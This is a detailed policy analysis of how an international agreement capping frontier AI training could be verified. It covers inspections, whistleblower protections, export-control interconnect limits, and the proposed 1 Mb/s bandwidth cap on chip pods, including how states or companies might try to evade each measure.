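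The strictest rule applies when the technical body judges that current methods can't show that certain chips are avoiding banned work. The owner must then switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the verifier doesn't need evidence of cheating.

Many of the mechanisms in the earlier sections still need years of development, so applying this rule today could shut down a large share of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that, until the technology matures, either inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off. The draft also lets the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, so chips that would otherwise be turned off could keep serving users under an interconnect limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard shutdown as the reliable last resort, and think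 better verification would make an agreement more attractive by making shutdowns unnecessary.

### Routine and challenge inspections

Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously. Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but couldn't take any data away. Both countries' inspectors would have to give written permission for the run, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized training runs.

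For undeclared sites, the draft provides *challenge inspections*:

1. A state presents credible information about a suspected site.
2. The Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The host country admits the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
4. The inspectors come from a list that both the accusing and the accused state have accepted.
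5. They report only what bears on the agreement.

A country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year, enough to follow up on tips but not to search the thousands of buildings that could hold a small cluster.

The second step is the weak one because, with two members and a consensus rule, either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse.

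As with AI, civilian companies own much of the equipment relevant to chemical weapons and have legitimate uses for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore relies on declarations, records and interviews with staff, as an AI agreement would. Member states declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply.

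The analogy is weaker on evidence, because chemical production can leave residues, while a data centre's operator can delete a model in much less than 24 hours. This hardly matters at an undeclared site, where the chips themselves prove the violation, but at a declared site the chips are legal and the inspectors would depend on whatever the taps and meters had recorded.

Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used the convention's right to request a challenge inspection. The right may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found the accusation too damaging to make. Either way, the convention shows that states will sign such a clause, but not that they will invoke it, let alone up to 20 times a year.

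### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who take part in a secret project know things that sensors don't record. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because these methods can test almost any kind of claim, from what a model can do to how many chips a factory made.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work on similar ones. They could also track where these researchers are employed. There are few enough researchers to make this manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A researcher's home government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that government is cheating, its presence would make it dangerous for the researcher to answer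 honestly.

The whistleblower rules cover employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with relatives who might suffer because of a disclosure. Governments may not punish them, and confidentiality contracts can't bind them. The technical body would run secure reporting channels, with an anonymous option, and member states would offer asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers and their families. The asylum offer has US precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

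The draft doesn't offer whistleblowers payment, because states might see it as bribing citizens to betray their country. Scher is more favourable to payment and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body that exposed a government might collect no penalty, in which case the member states would have to fund the rewards.

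MIRI considers whistleblower protection easy to adopt because it requires no new technology. But a state that is breaking the agreement is unlikely to respect its ban on retaliation, so whistleblowers there would have to rely mainly on asylum, which only protects those who can leave the country.

The chance of a report also grows with the number of insiders. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 500 insiders, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. With ten insiders, it is about 5%.

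### Disputed findings

If one state suspects another of a violation, the accused state has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and decide whether there was a violation. It can then demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

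This procedure could work against a third country, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the council apparently couldn't reach a verdict unless the accused country agreed. The draft therefore relies on each power's own judgement. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and each government also uses its intelligence agencies to run its own verification effort.

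A state with credible evidence could also take Protective Actions itself, ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first if there is time. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action, again by consensus.

The draft spells this out on the theory that a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But it doesn't define credible evidence, and the detectors described in the previous section can produce thousands of false alarms a day. A mismatch caused by a software bug could become a pretext for an attack. Switching off the disputed chips while the two sides investigated would be much safer, but the accused state could veto that as well.

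### Research that needs only a few chips

Researchers could still find ways to get more from each FLOP under a ceiling on training, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It restricts work on decentralised training because such methods would help developers train outside monitored sites.

This part of the agreement is harder to verify, because much research needs little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's cluster limit, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the computation at which monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

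He lists 28 mechanisms, most of them aimed at people and organisations. For secret projects, he prioritises whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, followed by interviews and international search warrants. The list also includes stings in which inspectors pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Polygraphs are a weaker option because scientists haven't established that they work as a screening tool.

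Known AI companies would accept closer supervision. An AI system could read all their code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Both sides would have to trust this system not to miss violations, and they would have to make sure that the company showed it all the code. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as US nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. A cheaper method is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, though Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent cheat.

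The most promising check is for inspectors to review the training code on all large clusters, where they may notice a method that nobody has published. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a team doing secret research would eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas. The check fails if the team has a large secret data centre of its own.

Scher also expects criminal penalties to deter most researchers. He guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The figure is for human researchers, but he expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems can't defect or claim asylum, and a small project would need few people who could.

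When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they could still assume that running existing models wouldn't greatly speed up the development of superintelligence. As that assumption weakens, inspectors will have to check what models are working on as well as whether anyone is training them. Scher suggests screening prompts and outputs automatically, or allowing chips to run only approved models. Neither measure would cover undeclared chips, and an interconnect limit wouldn't help, because it allows ordinary inference.

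### Sovereignty, secrecy and concentrated power

Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres and give a rival a say over which models their companies train. Scher and colleagues argue that states have accepted intrusive checks before, as when a 1987 treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's former missile plants for 13 years. Owners would keep their chips, and joining the agreement would be the only way to continue using large clusters without the threat of intervention.

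This arrangement suits the two leading powers better than other countries. Others could join the council only if its members let them, and amendments would take effect once the council agreed, even if the other parties did not. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

The secrecy objection is strongest for armies and intelligence agencies, whose computers could easily exceed the 16-chip limit. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. The authors admit that other states may find this unfair. A cheating government would also know to put a forbidden project at one of these sites.

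Companies and smaller states have a different worry, because the United States and China would both receive the technical body's information unfiltered. In another version of the draft, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the international body keeps details of declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. That would protect secrets better, but the United States and China would have to trust the body's judgement.

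A system that concentrates chips in monitored buildings and tracks researchers could serve an authoritarian government. Scher warns that officials could misuse the mechanisms to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues defend the draft by arguing that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency.

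The comparison is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is achievable and likely to concentrate power. Anyone else would have to accept the certain drawbacks of new surveillance in return for a doubtful benefit, and the draft leaves most of the safeguards for later negotiation.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

No current international initiative includes binding verification. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The framework does not yet have a text.

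A week later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The independent checks could develop into verification, but governments have not yet negotiated who would carry them out and whether a state could refuse them.

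Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

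Scher and colleagues expected a slow start and outlined a path in stages. The two powers would begin with joint declarations and early research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of major training runs. They would test ways of verifying chip use and negotiate a ban only in the third stage. The planned US–China dialogue, which experts expect to deal with incident notification, would belong to the first two stages.

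## Two earlier caps on chip-to-chip bandwidth

The draft agreement would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips instead of switching them off. This idea has two precedents. From October 2022 to November 2023, the United States used chip-to-chip speed as a criterion in an export rule. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a much stricter limit called the Fixed Set.

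### The 600 GB/s criterion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the export rule to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for military uses and surveillance. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these criteria:

- It could exchange data at 600 GB/s or more, adding up both directions and all its links except those to working memory.
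- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

BIS would refuse most licence applications. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second just meets the second criterion, and an H100, rated at about 1,000 trillion, exceeds it more than threefold. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both criteria, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing the chip's links without reducing its computing speed.

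BIS did anticipate that a manufacturer might try to avoid the rule by selling a fast chip with a software lock that the customer could remove, so the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. BIS also took the rate from the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so nobody had to measure it.

Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the A100's links at about 600 GB/s, so even a small cut took the A800 below the threshold. The H800 needed a larger cut. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's description of its hardware, reports a reduction from 900 to 400 GB/s, or from 450 to 200 GB/s in each direction. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which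 matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for training language models.

### Why BIS dropped it

In October 2023 BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the criteria. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives three reasons: public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS said chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes BIS as saying that the slightly weaker chips Nvidia kept selling provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

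The new rule restricted any chip above the old performance threshold, no matter how slow its links were. It also added a threshold for *performance density*, which relates a chip's performance to its size. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total performance.

These changes took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the same document, BIS defends the speed of its first rule by pointing out that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. The gap left by the bandwidth criterion had given them 13 months to buy chips, and BIS couldn't use the new rule to recall the ones they had bought.

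The United States has since loosened its policy again, deciding to sell China the H200, a successor to the H100. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expect the H200 to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

### What DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best-documented large training run on these chips is that of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

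DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Counting only those 37 billion, the main run took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but more than three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

The engineers adapted both the model and the training software to the slower links:

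- They gave each eight-chip server eight network cards of 400 Gb/s, to make up for some of the speed lost inside it.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, and relied on pipeline parallelism and on spreading the experts across chips.
- They scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which hid most of the communication time.
- They limited how far each token could travel. The model picks eight of 256 experts for a token, and these could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts on at most four. Each server receives the token once and passes it to the right chips over its internal links, so the traffic between servers falls by up to half.
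- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic.

Because of these changes, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication during training instead of the model's arithmetic. The engineers also tested a more compact number format, but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50–100% to the communication overhead.

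Dividing the computation by the GPU-hours suggests that each H800 achieved about 340 trillion FLOP per second, compared with the 400 trillion that Scher and Thiergart assume for an H100. This comparison makes the H800 look better than it should, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that these chips can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit. DeepSeek also didn't train the same model on H100s, so the exact slowdown from the H800's slower links is unknown. The slower links didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a competitive model, which it said performed comparably to the leading closed models of the time.

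### Fast links, slightly slowed

The export rule failed to prevent large-scale training mainly because it capped each chip's total transfer rate but not the number of chips a buyer could connect. Even after the cut, an H800's links inside the server were four times as fast as its 50 GB/s connection to other servers, which the rule didn't affect.

Suppose a developer trained Llama on pods of 128 H800s, with one 400 Gb/s card for each chip. Together, the cards could send 6.4 terabytes a second out of the pod. Sending the 810 GB gradient would take about 0.13 seconds, while the calculation in each training step would take about six seconds. A cap would have to be far lower and apply to the whole pod to make the network the main obstacle. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1 Mb/s is about 50 million times lower than the cards' combined bandwidth.

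Slowing the links inside a group can also hurt inference, which a verification agreement would be meant to allow. In a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips, every token travels between chips at every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that 50 GB/s links would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both are theoretical maximums, but the comparison suggests that an interconnect limit should leave the links inside a group at full speed and restrict only the traffic that crosses its boundary.

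### The Fixed Set

The Fixed Set does this. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper that also covers offline licensing. They were looking for security features that could justify exempting a chip from the export controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the paper with introducing interconnect limits as a verification mechanism.

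O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe how it would work:

1. The manufacturer assembles a number of chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect at high speed only to the others.
2. The chips can exchange very little data with anything outside the pod.
3. A *root of trust*, a secure component that the rest of the system relies on, checks that the connections are genuine.
4. The chips test themselves for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any.

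The owner could use the pod for inference with any model that fits in its memory, and for training small models or adjusting larger ones. Pod size determines how much training is practical. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a pod of eight H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a pod of 128 would need just over seven months. A pod of eight would also limit inference, since its 640 GB of memory would be slightly too small for DeepSeek-V3, whose weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. O'Gara and colleagues leave the pod size and the external bandwidth as open questions.

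### How to bind the chips together

The least disruptive option would be to use the software that already manages AI clusters, since it can report how the chips are connected. However, an owner could tamper with it, and data centres use equipment from different suppliers with different management tools. Individual devices could not easily replace this software because each detects too little of the network. A server's main processor detects its own connections, and a switch detects only the devices plugged into it.

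O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to chips in the same set. An outsider could still connect a cable but couldn't read the data. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt traffic on its PCIe connection to the server's main processor, but its faster links to other chips would probably need similar hardware. A weaker alternative is for chips to challenge each other at random times to prove their identity.

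The external limit also requires a way to measure traffic. According to Ansari, the RAND paper points out that H100s already have counters for the data passing over both kinds of link. With additional logic, a licence could set a maximum for each counter. The counters, the keys and the root of trust would all have to be as tamper-resistant as the security hardware described earlier.

### Bridges, detours and broken chips

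A cheater might not need to break every chip, because in data parallelism a pod can combine its chips' gradients internally and send out a single copy. A few compromised chips could then carry the gradients between pods. If one chip in a 128-chip set regained an ordinary 50 GB/s connection, it would need about 16 seconds to send Llama's gradient out and another 16 to receive the average, lengthening a six-second training step to about 38 seconds. With eight compromised chips, the exchange would take about four seconds and the whole step about ten. By breaking about 6% of the chips, the cheater could train at 60% of normal speed. Offline licensing doesn't have this weakness, because an attacker who breaks one chip's licence check gains only that chip.

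Data could also travel through the PCIe connection to the server's main processor, and from there to chips in other sets. This would be slower than a direct link, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to make it slower still. But the main processor needs this connection to send prompts and collect answers, so the designers couldn't close it. Training methods that need less communication are also a threat, because they could work within the bandwidth the limit allows.

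Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to replace them, but a pod that rejects all outside hardware would also reject replacements. Researchers haven't established whether a manufacturer could add a new chip to the pod's set without giving cheaters a way to add one too.

An *adjustable cap* would be more flexible. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it could communicate with, and only a regulator or another trusted body could change that limit. An operator could then replace broken parts or get permission for a larger cluster. But attackers could try to forge the message that raises the cap.

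A Fixed Set may be adequate against companies or smugglers but not against a state. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed easier export terms for chips with approved security features, which could include fixed sets or bandwidth limits. Under the rules he wanted to change, a company in some countries could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would reduce this to 200 in the countries where he saw the greatest smuggling risk, unless the chips had the approved features. Networked together, 1,700 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days, so splitting them into small sets would make a large difference. But Burga would not allow even chips with these features to be sold to China or Russia, because a motivated state might defeat the protection.

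### How the two caps compare

| | Export criterion | Fixed Set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the restriction sits | On each chip's total transfer rate | At the boundary of a group of chips |
| Severity | Mild: the H800 kept 44% of the H100's link speed | Severe outside the group, none inside it |
| Chips that can train one model together | Any number | Those in one set, unless the owner gets around the limit |
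| Who can remove it | Not the owner through software; BIS could change the rule for later exports | In the strict version, nobody after manufacture; with an adjustable cap, a regulator |
| Effect on chips already sold | None | None, if it depends on new security hardware |

The last row is a serious problem for any agreement that has to work soon, because the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use have neither restriction built in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* distinguishes limits inside the chip from limits that a facility enforces by keeping its pods physically separate. Facility-enforced limits need no new chips and would be relatively quick to introduce, but they depend on the facility's integrity and continuing oversight. In existing data centres, the verifier would therefore have to restrict the cables and switches around the chips.

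## The proposed limit of one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart adapt the Fixed Set to chips that data centres already own. Their version needs no security hardware in the chips, because inspectors control the equipment that connects each pod of about 128 chips to everything else. At 1 Mb/s, text can still pass in and out of a pod, but training a large model across many pods would take about 100 times as long as with fast links.

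In compute accounting, an operator can hide training by padding its declarations. The bandwidth limit also avoids this weakness, because verification only requires showing that the pods couldn't have worked together.

### The switch, the cables and the shielding

Each pod connects to the rest of the data centre through a network device with two settings. The fast setting allows 400 Gb/s, the normal speed of a link between servers, and the slow one allows 1 Mb/s. The operator changes the setting with a physical switch, which has to be plainly visible. Scher and Thiergart combine this device with other measures:

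- Cameras watch the switch and the cabling.
- Inspectors visit at random times to look for added connections.
- Inspectors also monitor the supply of approved slow cables, in case someone has modified them to carry more data.
- A metal enclosure called a Faraday cage could surround each pod and block radio signals.

The cage matters because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's would carry about 500 Mb/s, or 500 times the cap. Ordinary Ethernet cables are also too fast, typically carrying at least 1 Gb/s. Inspectors would have to find every other route, including the separate networks that operators use to manage their servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that their prototype monitor doesn't cover these networks.

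Large clusters need constant repairs, so inspectors couldn't simply seal the pods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. Meta traced roughly 78% of them, about six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 35 to network switches or cables. Each repair would give a cheater a chance to add a connection, so inspectors would probably have to supervise the technicians.

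Traffic between pods can stay encrypted, because inspectors only need to know how fast it can flow. AI companies have some experience with related measures. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic's security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make it harder to steal a model's weights.

### How much bandwidth training needs

Scher and Thiergart base their calculation on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published unusually detailed figures for it. The model dates from 2024, so the results illustrate the method rather than describe current systems. For most of the training run, Meta divided 16,384 H100s into 128 groups of 128. Each group held one copy of the model, with the layers divided into 16 stages and each layer split across eight chips. Scher and Thiergart take their pod size from these groups.

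A pod processes 131,072 tokens in each training step, which takes

131,072 tokens × 6 FLOP × 405 billion weights ÷ (128 chips × 400 trillion FLOP per second) ≈ 6.2 seconds

At this speed, the whole run would take 70 days. Meta reportedly took about 60, so the estimate is reasonable.

During each step, the pod has to send out an 810 GB gradient (Scher and Thiergart write 812) and receive the average, so the bandwidth needed in each direction is

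810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s

This is deliberately a low estimate. It assumes that a central server averages the gradients, which keeps each pod's traffic to a minimum, and that each number in the gradient takes 16 bits. Meta used 32 bits when it combined gradients across the groups, which would double the estimate. A cheater's central server could be any unmonitored computer outside the data centre, so the cap has to work without restricting that server.

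### How much bandwidth inference needs

For inference, Scher and Thiergart wanted a high estimate. Meta's figures show 16 GPUs reading about 5,000 prompt tokens a second. At the same speed per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000, and at 17 bits per token this comes to

40,000 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second, or 85 KB/s

Generating text is slower than reading prompts. The 16 GPUs produced about 1,000 tokens a second, so the whole pod would send out only 17 KB/s. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated that text enters a pod at 45 KB/s during training. They use the highest of the three figures, which assumes the pod spends all its time reading prompts.

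Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives the ratio of about 1.5 million. The inference figure, 85 KB/s, is the less reliable of the two. Chips in a larger pod may each process more tokens than chips in a group of 16, and little public data exists on large inference clusters. Newer hardware and models also process text much faster, and the figure leaves out the formatting around the tokens.

Compression could let the parties set the cap about 17 times lower. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably compress text to less than one bit per token, which would reduce the pod's needs from 85 KB/s to under 5 KB/s.

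### From the gap to a cap

Scher and Thiergart put the cap near the bottom of the range between 85 KB/s and 131 GB/s because developers can train with much less communication than ordinary data parallelism needs. Based on small experiments, they assume that pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress each exchange to a hundredth of its size. A pod would then send about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They also assume that the chips keep calculating during these transfers.

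The proposed cap is 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. It is meant to be high enough for inference while slowing even this kind of training by a factor of about 100. At 1 Mb/s, sending 8.1 GB takes 18 hours instead of 620 seconds, so training slows down about 105-fold.

A cheater who reduced the traffic by a further factor of 105 would escape the slowdown completely. This would be a reduction of about a million times compared with ordinary data parallelism. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, writing in July 2026, consider anything from 1 to 10 Mb/s reasonable, but the upper end of that range would leave a much smaller margin:

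| Total reduction in traffic | Bandwidth needed each way | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s | Slowdown at 10 Mb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 131 GB/s | 1,050,000-fold | 105,000-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.31 GB/s | 10,500-fold | 1,050-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 13.1 MB/s | 105-fold | 10.5-fold |
| 100,000-fold | 1.31 MB/s | 10.5-fold | Almost none |
| 1,050,000-fold | 125 KB/s | None | None |

The parties could gain some margin by setting different caps on incoming and outgoing traffic, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. A pod that generates 17 KB/s of text could operate under an outgoing cap of 25 KB/s. Pods have to send gradients as well as receive them during training, so that cap would slow the same low-communication training more than 500-fold.

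A state cheating under the cap would have a much stronger reason to reduce the traffic than most companies do, so current commercial practice is a poor guide to how far it could be reduced. If exchanging gradients takes 10% of the training time in a normal data centre, eliminating the exchange would save only 10%. Under the cap, the exchange takes more than 99% of the time, so halving the traffic would nearly halve the length of the run.

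The 105-fold figure compares capped pods with the same chips on a fast network. Under the cap, Llama's 70-day run would take about 20 years, only slightly less than the roughly 23 years one pod would need on its own. But the cap applies to each pod, so adding pods also adds bandwidth. With ten times as many pods (about 164,000 chips), the run would take about two years if the model learned as well with ten times as much text between exchanges. That is doubtful, because the pods would exchange gradients only about 930 times in the whole run, but a state with millions of chips might try it.

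The cap also does not limit training inside a single pod, so an agreement with a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP would need pods of fewer than 128 chips.

### Splitting one model across the pods

A cheater could also try pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of one model in different pods. For Llama, the activations and returning gradients for one token contain about 31,000 times as much data as the token itself. Scher and Thiergart use a conservative estimate of at least 1,000 times. Both figures are far below the 1.5 million for data parallelism, so they check separately whether the cap would still work.

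In their example, an operator claims to be running inference on 128 pods of 128 H100s. It is secretly training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one section in each pod. To reduce the traffic, it has made the layers narrow, so that the activations for each token are 5,000 numbers instead of Llama's 16,384. At 16 bits each, that is 80,000 bits per token:

1,000,000 bits per second ÷ 80,000 bits per token = 12.5 tokens per second

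If compression and other tricks reduced the traffic 100-fold, the model could train on 1,250 tokens per second. Llama's normal training processed about 2.6 million per second, roughly 2,000 times as many. The cheater's actual speed would be half the estimate, because a pod in the middle of the chain receives activations from one neighbour and gradients from the other, and both count towards its incoming cap.

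However, the comparison with Llama makes the cap look more effective than it is. The secret model is much larger, so it would train slowly even on a fast network. If each section were as large as Llama, the 128 pods could process at most about 21,000 tokens per second without the cap. The cap would reduce this to 1,250 tokens per second, which is only about 17 times slower.

The cheater would still end up with a poor model, because it would have about 52 trillion weights and very little text to learn from. At 1,250 tokens per second, it would train on about 39 billion tokens in a year, one 400th of what Llama received. By Meta's scaling calculations, a model of 402 billion weights should train on 16.55 trillion tokens, and the amount of text should increase with the computation. The secret model's training would nevertheless pass 10^25 FLOP within a year, so it could break an agreement's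 ceiling without producing a very useful model.

Better designs could narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart point out that the width of a model's layers grows more slowly than its total size, so a much larger model needs only slightly more bandwidth between its sections. Activations might also compress much further in models where most of them are zero.

### Smaller pods or a looser cap

The verifier can also make training difficult by limiting the size of the pod. Around ten H100s have enough memory to run inference on Llama, and larger pods mainly make inference more efficient, but training needs far more memory. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives the conventional figure as about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes, so it can hold a complete copy for training. A pod of 16 has 1.3 terabytes, which is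 enough to serve Llama but not to train it.

With 16-chip pods, a cheater would have to split every copy of the model across several pods and send activations through the slow links between them. Pods this small would also make inference less efficient for honest operators. Scher and Thiergart also mention four-chip pods, which would make it hard even to run a very large model.

Lucid Computing, a company working on verification systems, relies more on memory in its own design. Each pod would be a rack of 72 GPUs, just large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights. A router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod, so a pod holding one section of a model couldn't reliably pass its results to the pod with the next section. Training a model with 60 trillion weights would require the memory of 36 to 71 pods for each copy. Lucid Computing estimates that this training would take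 at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as it would on a normal network. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company hasn't yet built the system or tested it by attacking it.

Lucid Computing's cap is 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's. That is ample for images and new kinds of inference, but it is almost ten times what the low-communication version of the Llama run would need. One rack also has enough memory for a training copy of Llama. Random routing is less of an obstacle here, because every pod needs the same averaged gradient. The company concedes that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier, and its main aim is to prevent the training of larger ones.

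### Loading a model through a slow link

At 125 KB/s, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take 75 days. Operators replace their models more often than that, so Scher and Thiergart would let them use the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights would arrive in about 16 seconds.

The length of these windows matters because pods could also use them to train together. If the fast setting stayed on for an hour in every 48, a cheater using low-communication methods could train at full speed for one 48th of the time. The slowdown would be at most 48-fold, less than half of what the cap is meant to impose. A window of a minute would allow only one or two exchanges, with about 28,000 training steps between windows.

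Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that loading a model moves data in only one direction. A device that opened the fast link only for incoming data would let the operator load a model, while gradients would still have to leave at 125 KB/s. They also suggest three other approaches:

- The verifier could measure average traffic over a long period. At 1 Mb/s, however, this would allow the operator to load Llama only once every 75 days.
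- It could make exceptions for rare bursts, which would work much like the fast windows.
- The operator could first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the pod may receive them and then pass them on.

The trusted server offers the most control but sacrifices some of the privacy the limit provides, because it has to examine the weights. The server would also need a list of approved models, since the updated weights from a secret training run look like those of any other model. An operator could reduce the number of transfers by keeping copies of its usual models on disks inside the pod.

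The 75-day figure overstates how well the slow link protects against theft. If 128 pods each sent out a different part of the weights, the whole model could leave the data centre in 14 hours. Scher and Thiergart make a similar distinction when comparing their cap with Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to limit uploads from a whole data centre. A ten-hour delay for every exchange of gradients might be enough to deter distributed training, but a delay of that length wouldn't stop someone from stealing a model.

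### Easy to adopt, easy to abandon

An operator can undo the limit by moving the switches or replacing the networking equipment. This makes the limit easier to accept, for a government that is unsure about an agreement, than destroying chips or building permanent restrictions into them. The parties could change the pod size or the cap as inference changed, and lift the limit if they later found a way to do large training runs safely.

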